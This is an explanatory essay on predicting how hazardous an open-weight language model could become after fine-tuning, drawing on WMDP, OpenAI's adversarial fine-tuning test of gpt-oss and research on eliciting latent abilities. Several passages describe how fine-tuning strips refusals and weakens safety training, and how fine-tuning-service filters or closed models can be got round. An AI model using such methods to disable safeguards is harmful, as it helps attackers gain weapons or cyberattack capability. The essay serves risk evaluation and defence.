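# Predicting how hazardous a model could become after fine-tuning from measurements on the unmodified model

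## What is being predicted, and why anyone wants a forecast

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The first and most expensive stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to write up medical notes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning lets people who could never spend that much build on such a model.

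Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on tasks that would help someone do serious harm. The direct way to measure this is a full fine-tuning test, in which an evaluator trains a copy of the model on hazardous tasks as hard as a stated budget allows and then scores it. That takes time, computing power, specialist data and staff who know how to train models. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that need far fewer resources and might forecast the result. They take these measurements on the unmodified model, meaning the developer's version before any outsider changes the weights.

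### Who can change a model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, fine-tune it on whatever data they like and pass on the altered version. Some companies keep their weights private but offer a fine-tuning service. The company trains a copy of the model on examples the customer sends in, and the customer uses that copy through the company's servers. The company can screen the examples, but Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) warned in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that such filters may be easy to get around. Attackers could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of this as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

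Outsiders have used this freedom to fine-tune thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). One capable person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else, because others can download the altered copy. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, since training on ordinary, harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. However, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

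A developer who releases weights cannot take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, after outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which no one could recall in the same way. People can modify released weights, so a safety test of the model as shipped covers only one of the models that could result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should also cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

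Few developers of open-weight models report such tests. A forecast would appeal to them because they may have several candidate versions to assess before a release date. A platform that hosts other people's models may have thousands to assess, and Casper and colleagues list the cost of fine-tuning as one of the obstacles to evaluating models on that scale. A cheap measurement that only picked out the twenty models worth a full test would save a great deal of work.

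### Measuring hazardous capability by proxy

In this literature, a hazardous capability is one that would substantially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators rarely measure it directly and instead use proxies, which are tasks that require similar knowledge or skill but are safe enough to test. Bengio and colleagues explain that an experiment on real weapons work could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and that the published results might themselves be dangerous.

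The simplest proxy is a multiple-choice test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost over $200,000 to write. The published version has 3,668 questions; another version of the paper has 4,157. Academics and consultants wrote questions about material that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything they judged sensitive. Random guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the period, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones.

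Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive, to test the harmless public questions as a proxy for harmful ones. Two models scored about as well on the private set as on the public one, and after the team trained both models to lose the knowledge, scores on the two sets fell together. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the sensitive ones, though it covers only two models and one subject.

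Li and colleagues think a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, while a model that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. That seems right for a model whose weights never change. But if outsiders can fine-tune the model, a low score is no longer reassuring, because it describes the model only before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues themselves note that users can put hazardous knowledge back into a model by fine-tuning it.

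Laboratory troubleshooting questions test more than recall. The evaluator describes a failed experiment or a flawed protocol and scores the model on finding the fault. Much of the knowledge needed is tacit, the kind people usually pick up through lab work. Models have become good at this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

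The usual proxy for cyberattack ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) grade these exercises by difficulty, from high-school to professional level, and add cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model must chain many steps together.

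All of these measures can overstate the hazard. A troubleshooting score does not cover obtaining equipment and regulated materials or carrying out a difficult procedure by hand, which some experts regard as a serious remaining barrier for novices, and the cyber ranges are simpler than a real company's network. The measures can also understate the hazard, because an exercise records a failure wherever the model gets stuck, even if a human partner could easily have helped it continue.

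### The fine-tuned score

The quantity to forecast is the highest score on a hazardous task that fine-tuning reaches within a stated budget. For a model $M$, a task $T$ and a budget $B$, it can be written

$$S(M, T, B) = \max_{f:\ \mathrm{cost}(f)\, \le\, B} \ \mathrm{score}_T\big(f(M)\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over the ways of fine-tuning the model, that is, over choices of data, training method, length of training and so on. With a budget of zero the only option is to leave the model alone, and $S$ is the unmodified model's own score. As the budget grows $S$ can only stay level or rise, since a richer attacker can always do what a poorer one could.

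An attacker with enough money and data could in effect pretrain a new model, so the starting model $M$ would hardly matter and every model would get the same forecast. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. A statement that a model "could reach 70%" after fine-tuning is therefore empty without the attacker's budget. The ranking of two models can also depend on the budget. One model might improve quickly with a little training and then level off, while another starts slowly and ends higher, so an attacker with a hundred dollars and one with a million would choose different models.

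An attacker's budget is hard to state because there is no agreed unit for it. Casper and colleagues list tokens of training text, training steps, computing power and human effort as measures in use. The choice of unit can make a model seem more resistant than it is. For example, they observe that an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they say it is unclear whether collecting the training data would hold an attacker back. Wallace and colleagues considered an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. These two budgets differ by something like five orders of magnitude, so a forecast made for one attacker is of very little use for the other.

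A fixed dollar budget also buys more fine-tuning each year. Chan and colleagues surveyed the techniques that make fine-tuning cheaper. One of them, low-rank adaptation, cut the number of parameters that had to change in GPT-3 by four orders of magnitude with about the same performance, and a later method that combined it with lower-precision arithmetic cut the memory needed fifteen-fold. Because nobody can recall released weights, a forecast for an open model has to account for next year's prices as well as today's.

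Comparing any low-compute signal with the "true" answer is also difficult because nobody can try every $f$. Casper and colleagues call an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive, and results shift with the learning rate, the training algorithm and above all the contents of the training data. The best score a team finds in a full fine-tuning test is therefore only a lower bound on $S$. If a signal predicts a higher score than the test found, the signal may be wrong, or the team may not have trained the model well enough.

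### Where the gain comes from

Fine-tuning can raise a hazardous-task score in quite different ways, and a forecast may have to cover all of them.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a hazard test without adding any ability, by removing refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refused question scores zero even if the model could have answered it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more hazardous by improving its use of tools. A model with a web browser can look up facts it doesn't know, and a model with a command line can try an attack, read the error message and try again. Training with these tools can make a model much better at both without teaching it new facts.

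Fine-tuning can also give a model new knowledge or skills. After training on examples from the domain, it can answer questions or carry out steps that no prompt would have elicited before. It is often hard to tell whether training taught the model something new or only elicited an ability it already had.

These gains do not simply add up. A better browser doesn't help a model that refuses to use it, so the gain credited to each source depends on the order in which the evaluator removes the obstacles. The gains are also unlikely to show up in the same measurements. How well a model predicts virology text plausibly has some bearing on what it could learn about virology, but there is less reason to expect it to bear on how well the model would use a command line.

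Refusals should be treated separately because they are so easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the standard forms of safety training, and any attacker worth worrying about could run many times more. A forecast should therefore start from a helpful-only version, a copy that the developer has trained to stop refusing while keeping its other abilities. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score gave no information about how well it could answer.

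Refusals can distort a comparison between models. Suppose, as an invented example, that model X scores 5 on some test as shipped, 60 in its helpful-only version and 66 after training on the domain, while model Y scores 40, 42 and 58. Y looks far more dangerous as shipped, but X scores higher in the helpful-only version and after training. X also appears to gain 61 points from fine-tuning, but 55 of those come from removing refusals, and a measurement of knowledge or skill could forecast at most the other 6.

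The helpful-only score is also the baseline for every other signal. It is a crude forecast that assumes further training will change little, and a more elaborate measurement is worth having only if it predicts the fine-tuned score better than this baseline does. Making a helpful-only version takes some training. Developers can do this fairly easily, but an outside evaluator with access only through a company's servers may not be able to do it at all.

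### The cheap signals and what to ask of them

Researchers have proposed four families of signals. Held-out loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was absent from its training data. The idea is that a model that predicts virology papers well has already absorbed much of what fine-tuning would draw on. In few-shot and many-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples, or hundreds, into the prompt without changing the weights, and treats the improvement as a preview of what training on such examples would achieve. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to test what information they hold, since models may hold more information than their answers show. An observational scaling law is a curve fitted across many released models that relates a quantity that is easy to obtain, such as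 general ability or training compute, to scores on hazardous tasks, and is then used to predict a new model's score.

These signals can serve two purposes. A hosting platform deciding where to spend its testing money needs a signal that ranks models in the order that full fine-tuning tests would, though a few models out of place do little damage. A developer about to publish weights wants to know whether a low reading rules out a dangerous fine-tuned score, so that it can skip the full test. For that decision, the worst error matters much more than the average one. A signal could order twenty-nine of thirty models perfectly and still be useless to the developer because it underestimated the thirtieth. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set their capability triggers more conservatively than developers of closed ones, because few controls remain after release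 to limit the effects of a mistake. If a forecast replaces the full test, its error uses up part of that margin.

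## The case for running the full fine-tuning test

Developers usually test an open-weight model in the form they publish. Wallace and colleagues note that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 models estimated possible harms from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. They consider this a basic flaw because outsiders can change the weights. People who want a full fine-tuning test before every frontier open-weight release agree.

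### Why a low score does not reassure

An ordinary evaluation of an open-weight model gives only a lower bound on how hazardous the model could become, because anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it. If the model scores 60% on a hazardous-task test, the developer already has a good reason to hold the weights back. If it scores 10%, its score after fine-tuning could be anywhere above that, so the evaluation cannot show that the model is safe.

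Tse and colleagues argue that standard tests, in which the evaluator sends prompts and grades the answers, give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. A company that keeps its weights private can judge its system as it intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but they argue that the developer of an open-weight model has to judge what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. They call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Casper and colleagues also consider such tests necessary, and add that if evaluators look only at the model as shipped, a developer can improve its results with superficial safeguards that an outsider will remove.

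Nobody knows how many points a developer should add to the released model's score as a safety margin in place of the full test. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so a margin measured on small models would be too small for large ones. Casper and colleagues report that extended reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples have lifted models well above their advertised performance, and they describe these hidden capabilities as poorly understood in open-weight models. Outsiders can also merge a model with others, prune it or train a second model on its outputs, and any of these might raise the score.

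Tse and colleagues claim slightly too much when they write that simulated attacks on the weights provide "tighter upper bounds" on what a model can do. Strictly, these attacks provide a better lower bound, because evaluators cannot try every way of fine-tuning. The best score they find is reassuring only if we believe they trained the model about as well as a real attacker with the same budget would. How plausible that is depends on the evaluators. A failed attempt to raise a model's score shows very little if it comes from a small university group, but a good deal more if it comes from a leading developer using its best methods.

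### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who cannot build a model of the same quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. The model had already been trained extensively on a broad range of tasks, so they expected it to improve in particular areas without a dramatic change in its general ability.

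Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the budget above. Whether an attacker could build a rival to gpt-oss, rather than only fine-tune it, therefore depends less on computing for the final training run than on expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

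The team began with a helpful-only version that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology using a web browser, and another to do the same on cybersecurity using a command line and a browser.

The researchers compared the results with two kinds of model. The first was OpenAI's o3, which represented the most an attacker might get from a closed model. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests, reasoning that a skilled user can sometimes trick a closed model or split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They used these to estimate the release's marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what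 people could already do with existing models. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not intervene once the weights were out.

The biology version took four internal tests. The expert figures come from biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
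| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (experts' most common answer) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the fault in a published laboratory procedure | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
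| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the fault in a procedure that is not available online | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Significantly above all three |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts on the long-form questions, which the released model had refused to answer. It still did worse than the experts at finding faults in published procedures, even though the team had added training aimed at that weakness. No model reached the expert score on TroubleshootingBench, and the released gpt-oss already scored significantly higher than the other open-weight models.

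The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is best read as a tie, since some of the confidence intervals are several points wide. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before release. OpenAI's model card covers the release version and puts o3 first on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the difference as 1.2 points in o3's favour.

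SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, and OpenAI ran four more tests, covering knowledge of particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. Averaged over the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also carried out a broader assessment with longer design tasks and manual probing. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model was generally above DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, but OpenAI compared them itself and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

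Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the weights.

### Where the gains came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a browser. The effect of refusals is clearest on the long-form questions, where the score climbed from about zero to above the expert level during training. They attribute a smaller part of the improvement to real gains in ability. Using more computing power at the time of answering, by having several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most common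 answer, did not raise the scores.

Fine-tuning barely changed cybersecurity scores. On the professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, which the team had kept out of training, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, though the model card puts the best one only 3 points behind. On the five cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that models solved at least one scenario with hints, but a caption in the model card reports that none did.

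The paper gives several reasons for the flat result, similar to those it gives for biology. The original model never refused a request in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly mattered, because the fine-tuned model did not try to use it in 74% of its attempts and found helpful information by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks rather than from anything specific to hacking. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or gave up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks.

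Other methods the team tried added at most four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain just by letting the model try again. OpenAI's measure, pass@k, counts an exercise as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and they fitted the curve

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $\alpha$ describes how far repeated attempts resemble each other. If $\alpha$ is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If it is smaller, the model tends to fail again in the way it failed before, and extra attempts are worth less. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional exercises after 367 attempts. The model card describes 16 attempts per exercise, so if the curve rests on similar data, that figure is a long extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced group working on its own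 machines could afford hundreds of attempts, but that they would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

In cybersecurity, the released model's score would have predicted the fine-tuned score to within the noise. In biology, a helpful-only version with a browser would probably have come close. Supporters of the full test can answer that nobody could have known this beforehand. The same developer applied the same general approach to one model in both subjects, and the score rose substantially in biology but barely changed in cybersecurity. The explanation based on refusals and browsing came after the results. To use it to forecast the next model's score, an evaluator would need some reason to think that fine-tuning would not raise that score in other ways.

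### What a full test can miss

The fine-tuned model may well have scored below what a real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues say that their training set was fairly small and covered some skills well but others not at all. The software around the model was basic, and more elaborate set-ups have improved results in other studies. Many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and further pretraining might have added more knowledge than their method did. However, a comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini gave them some reason to doubt that training on biology text would bring quick gains.

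Outside reviewers found some of the gaps. OpenAI showed an early draft to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to SecureBio and to the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It added training on finding faults in laboratory procedures and a test whose contents could not have leaked onto the internet. It declined an urgent request to use a stronger method of choosing among several attempts in every evaluation, saying that partial trials had suggested limited gains. The review makes the final result more credible, but it also shows that a well-funded team's first version of such a test can leave out things that informed outsiders consider important. Most developers will not have reviewers of this kind.

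The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do in an attacker's hands. For OpenAI's purpose, the error was on the cautious side, since it made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. But the study's results can't be used to rank the models by their fine-tuned scores. For example, a developer who wanted to know whether Kimi K2 would gain more from fine-tuning than gpt-oss did would find only a score for gpt-oss after fine-tuning and a score for Kimi K2 before it.

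Marginal comparisons can also mislead over time. Each new model may add only a little to what existing models can do, then become part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any single large step, so developers need to watch the absolute level too. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically for the same reason.

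The strongest objection to the full test is its cost, which includes more than computing. OpenAI used a training system that it describes as leading the field, biologists who wrote questions, and others who answered them to set the expert scores. TroubleshootingBench alone needed 52 laboratory procedures and 12 PhD experts. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. This helps their argument, because the test then assumes an attacker more skilled than a novice, but a developer without such staff would run a weaker test. The developer also has to prevent leaks of a model it has deliberately made as dangerous as it can. OpenAI did not release its versions.

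Developers that change a candidate model several times before launch may also have to test it several times. Tse and colleagues want them to retest the affected parts whenever the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the model's ability to use tools or the way it will be released changes materially. For models well below the frontier, they accept lighter measures, including simplified evaluation. Their case for the full test is thus strongest for a small number of models, which someone still has to identify.

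### Who has run one

Very few developers have published such a test. Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning evaluations before release. The technical reports for most other frontier open-weight models contain no evaluations of weight tampering. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues also draw their examples of advanced releases from 2025, so their claim may not cover releases in 2026.

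Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a later case. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta said it evaluated the model against its own safety framework for open-weight releases, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model "moderate or lower risk" for chemical and biological hazards, cybersecurity, and loss of control, but marks the last two ratings as "inferred". A rating alone does not show whether the developer fine-tuned the model on hazardous tasks, and "inferred" suggests that Meta based the cybersecurity rating on indirect evidence.

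A lighter evaluation is easier to defend for Muse Glimmer because it is not a frontier model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model 35 on the firm's index of general ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship at the time. The Indian Express quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. By Tse and colleagues' standard, that release would require much more than an inferred rating.

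Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, instead released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release leaves time to run a full fine-tuning test while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. In describing the release, Tse and colleagues do not say whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on hazardous tasks.

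This thin record also makes forecasts of fine-tuned scores hard to test. Researchers can only check whether an inexpensive measurement on the unmodified model predicts its fine-tuned score if they already know that score. The gpt-oss study provides one such model at the frontier, and fine-tuning produced a clear gain in only one of its two subjects.

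## The case for reading the unmodified model

OpenAI's cybersecurity training on gpt-oss barely moved the model's scores. If most fine-tuning had so little effect, evaluators would rarely need to fine-tune a model and test the result. A serious argument for expecting this of much fine-tuning is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill, and fine-tuning mostly makes them easier to use. On this view, pretraining has largely determined the fine-tuned score before an attacker fine-tunes the model, and an evaluator only has to find a way to estimate that score from the unmodified model.

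No one appears to have claimed in print that inexpensive measurements of the unmodified model could fully replace the fine-tuning test for hazardous capabilities. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) come closest in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, which studies the theoretical limits of predicting a model's performance before fine-tuning it. They argue that such predictions could save much of the expense, but they are concerned with the cost of fine-tuning in general. Anyone making the case for hazardous tasks has to assemble it from research on how much fine-tuning adds to what a model can already do.

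### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has or teach it one it lacks. For example, a pretrained model that can add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", but it might also reply "A simple addition problem", since either is a reasonable continuation. One solved example would show which reply the user wants, and the model's score on sums would jump although it had learned no arithmetic. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and think the distinction matters for safety. People with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, a barrier the researchers expect to be more predictable.

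Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* applies the same idea to post-training, the training that developers do between pretraining and release. It describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model, and compares it to a Formula 1 season. A team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and can end up with a much faster car.

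The analogy supports only part of the case for forecasting. The chassis limits what a team can achieve, but the best teams improve far more over a season than the others, so nobody could predict the final lap times from the chassis alone. Similarly, even if fine-tuning only elicits abilities the model already has, a skilled attacker and a clumsy one could get very different scores.

Researchers call a stronger version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They concluded that models acquire almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches them which style of response to use.

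A forecast can work only if fine-tuning mostly elicits capabilities the model already has, and if an evaluator can measure those capabilities without doing the fine-tuning. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence for the first condition, but the second doesn't follow from it.

### How little it takes to bring out an ability

Limiting how much of a model fine-tuning can change is one way to show that it adds little. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands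 of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions, recovered 95% of the gap.

The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then steeply, and then levelling off. The same pattern appeared across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

These results are hard to explain as teaching. A parameter is usually 16 bits, so a hundred of them hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which is too little for a school mathematics course. The ability must have been almost entirely in the pretrained model, with the hundred parameters acting as a kind of switch. The 50% figure is the best case, though, and closing the rest of the gap took far more parameters.

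*用13个参数学习推理* ("Learning to reason with 13 parameters", 2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, after training that adjusted only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the same thing more generally. They ask for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when the program has access to the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights, and its length in bits shows how much information someone had to add. In symbols, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

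$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\},$$

where $P$ ranges over programs. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so they searched for short programs that worked, and each one gave them an upper bound.

The programs they found were very short. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. A program of just under 4,000 bits also improved Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4.

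This gives one possible unit for the attacker's budget. If $B$ in $S(M,T,B)$ is the length of the program in bits, the best score found at each length is a lower-bound estimate of the fine-tuned score at that budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the framework to open-weight releases by subtracting the length of the shortest program that uses the model from the length of the shortest program that doesn't. A small difference for an unsafe task would mean that releasing the weights doesn't make the task easier. They can't yet calculate the difference because they have no good way to estimate how long the program would have to be without a model.

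However, a short program can take a lot of work to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it, which may have trained on the full dataset. Counting trained parameters has the same problem, since someone can train ten parameters on many examples.

The count also depends on the training method. The 13-parameter result came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. According to *用13个参数学习推理*, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. An evaluator who used only the supervised method would therefore greatly overestimate how large an update is needed to bring out the ability.

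### Excess description length

Parameter counts and program lengths show how small a change can be enough, but not how much a model learned from a particular set of examples. Donoway and colleagues developed a measure for that called excess description length (EDL), which treats learning as compression.

If a model gives a probability of $p$ to the correct answer on an example, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that gives the correct answer a 25% chance has a loss of 2 bits, and one that gives it a 93% chance has a loss of about 0.1 bits. The loss is also the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has a copy of the same model, so an answer the model already expects takes very few bits to send.

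Now suppose the sender and the receiver both train their copies on each answer as soon as it has been sent. Their copies stay identical, and later answers become cheaper to send as the models improve. The total cost of sending all $n$ answers is the minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer and $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. Each loss is computed before the model trains on that answer, so memorising the answer afterwards can't lower the loss.

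Some of the total is a cost that training never removes, because even the final model won't predict every answer perfectly. EDL subtracts it:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \mathrm{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Suppose a model's losses on five training examples are 2.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1 bits. MDL is the sum of the training losses, 3.0 bits. At the final test loss, five examples would total $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ bits, so EDL is $3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$ bits. The first example contributes 1.9 bits of this, the second 0.5 and the third 0.1, so the model learned what it needed from about three examples.

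If the answers are random, EDL is about zero. With four equally likely answers, encoding each one takes about 2 bits however long training continues, and the final model still needs 2 bits for a new one. Training may let the model memorise answers it has seen, but it can't help the model predict new ones. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the answers in real datasets, EDL fell to near zero, as the theory predicts.

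Elicitation and teaching differ in how EDL changes as the training set grows. The invented numbers below illustrate this, and the first three rows continue the worked example.

| Case | Training examples | MDL (bits) | Final test loss (bits) | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Elicitation | 5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Elicitation | 10 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
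| Teaching | 10 | 20 | 1.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Teaching | 100 | 170 | 0.7 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Teaching | 1,000 | 485 | 0.3 | 185 | 0.19 |

In elicitation, the first example is the most informative, and EDL per example falls steadily after it. In teaching, EDL per example rises at first, because the early examples help little until the model has seen enough others. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model in which a task involves many separate concepts and the learner has to meet each one at least once. If there are 50 equally common concepts, it takes about 225 random examples on average to meet them all. The learner can't do the task until it has met the last few concepts, so the examples that supply them are worth more than the early ones. In the table, elicitation reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.1 bits with a total EDL of 2.5 bits, while teaching needs 185 bits for a slightly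 smaller improvement.

A model may also have to learn the format of the answers. It learns the format quickly, so EDL per example can drop early in training even when the task itself requires teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that real models show these patterns. When a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, with tasks in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

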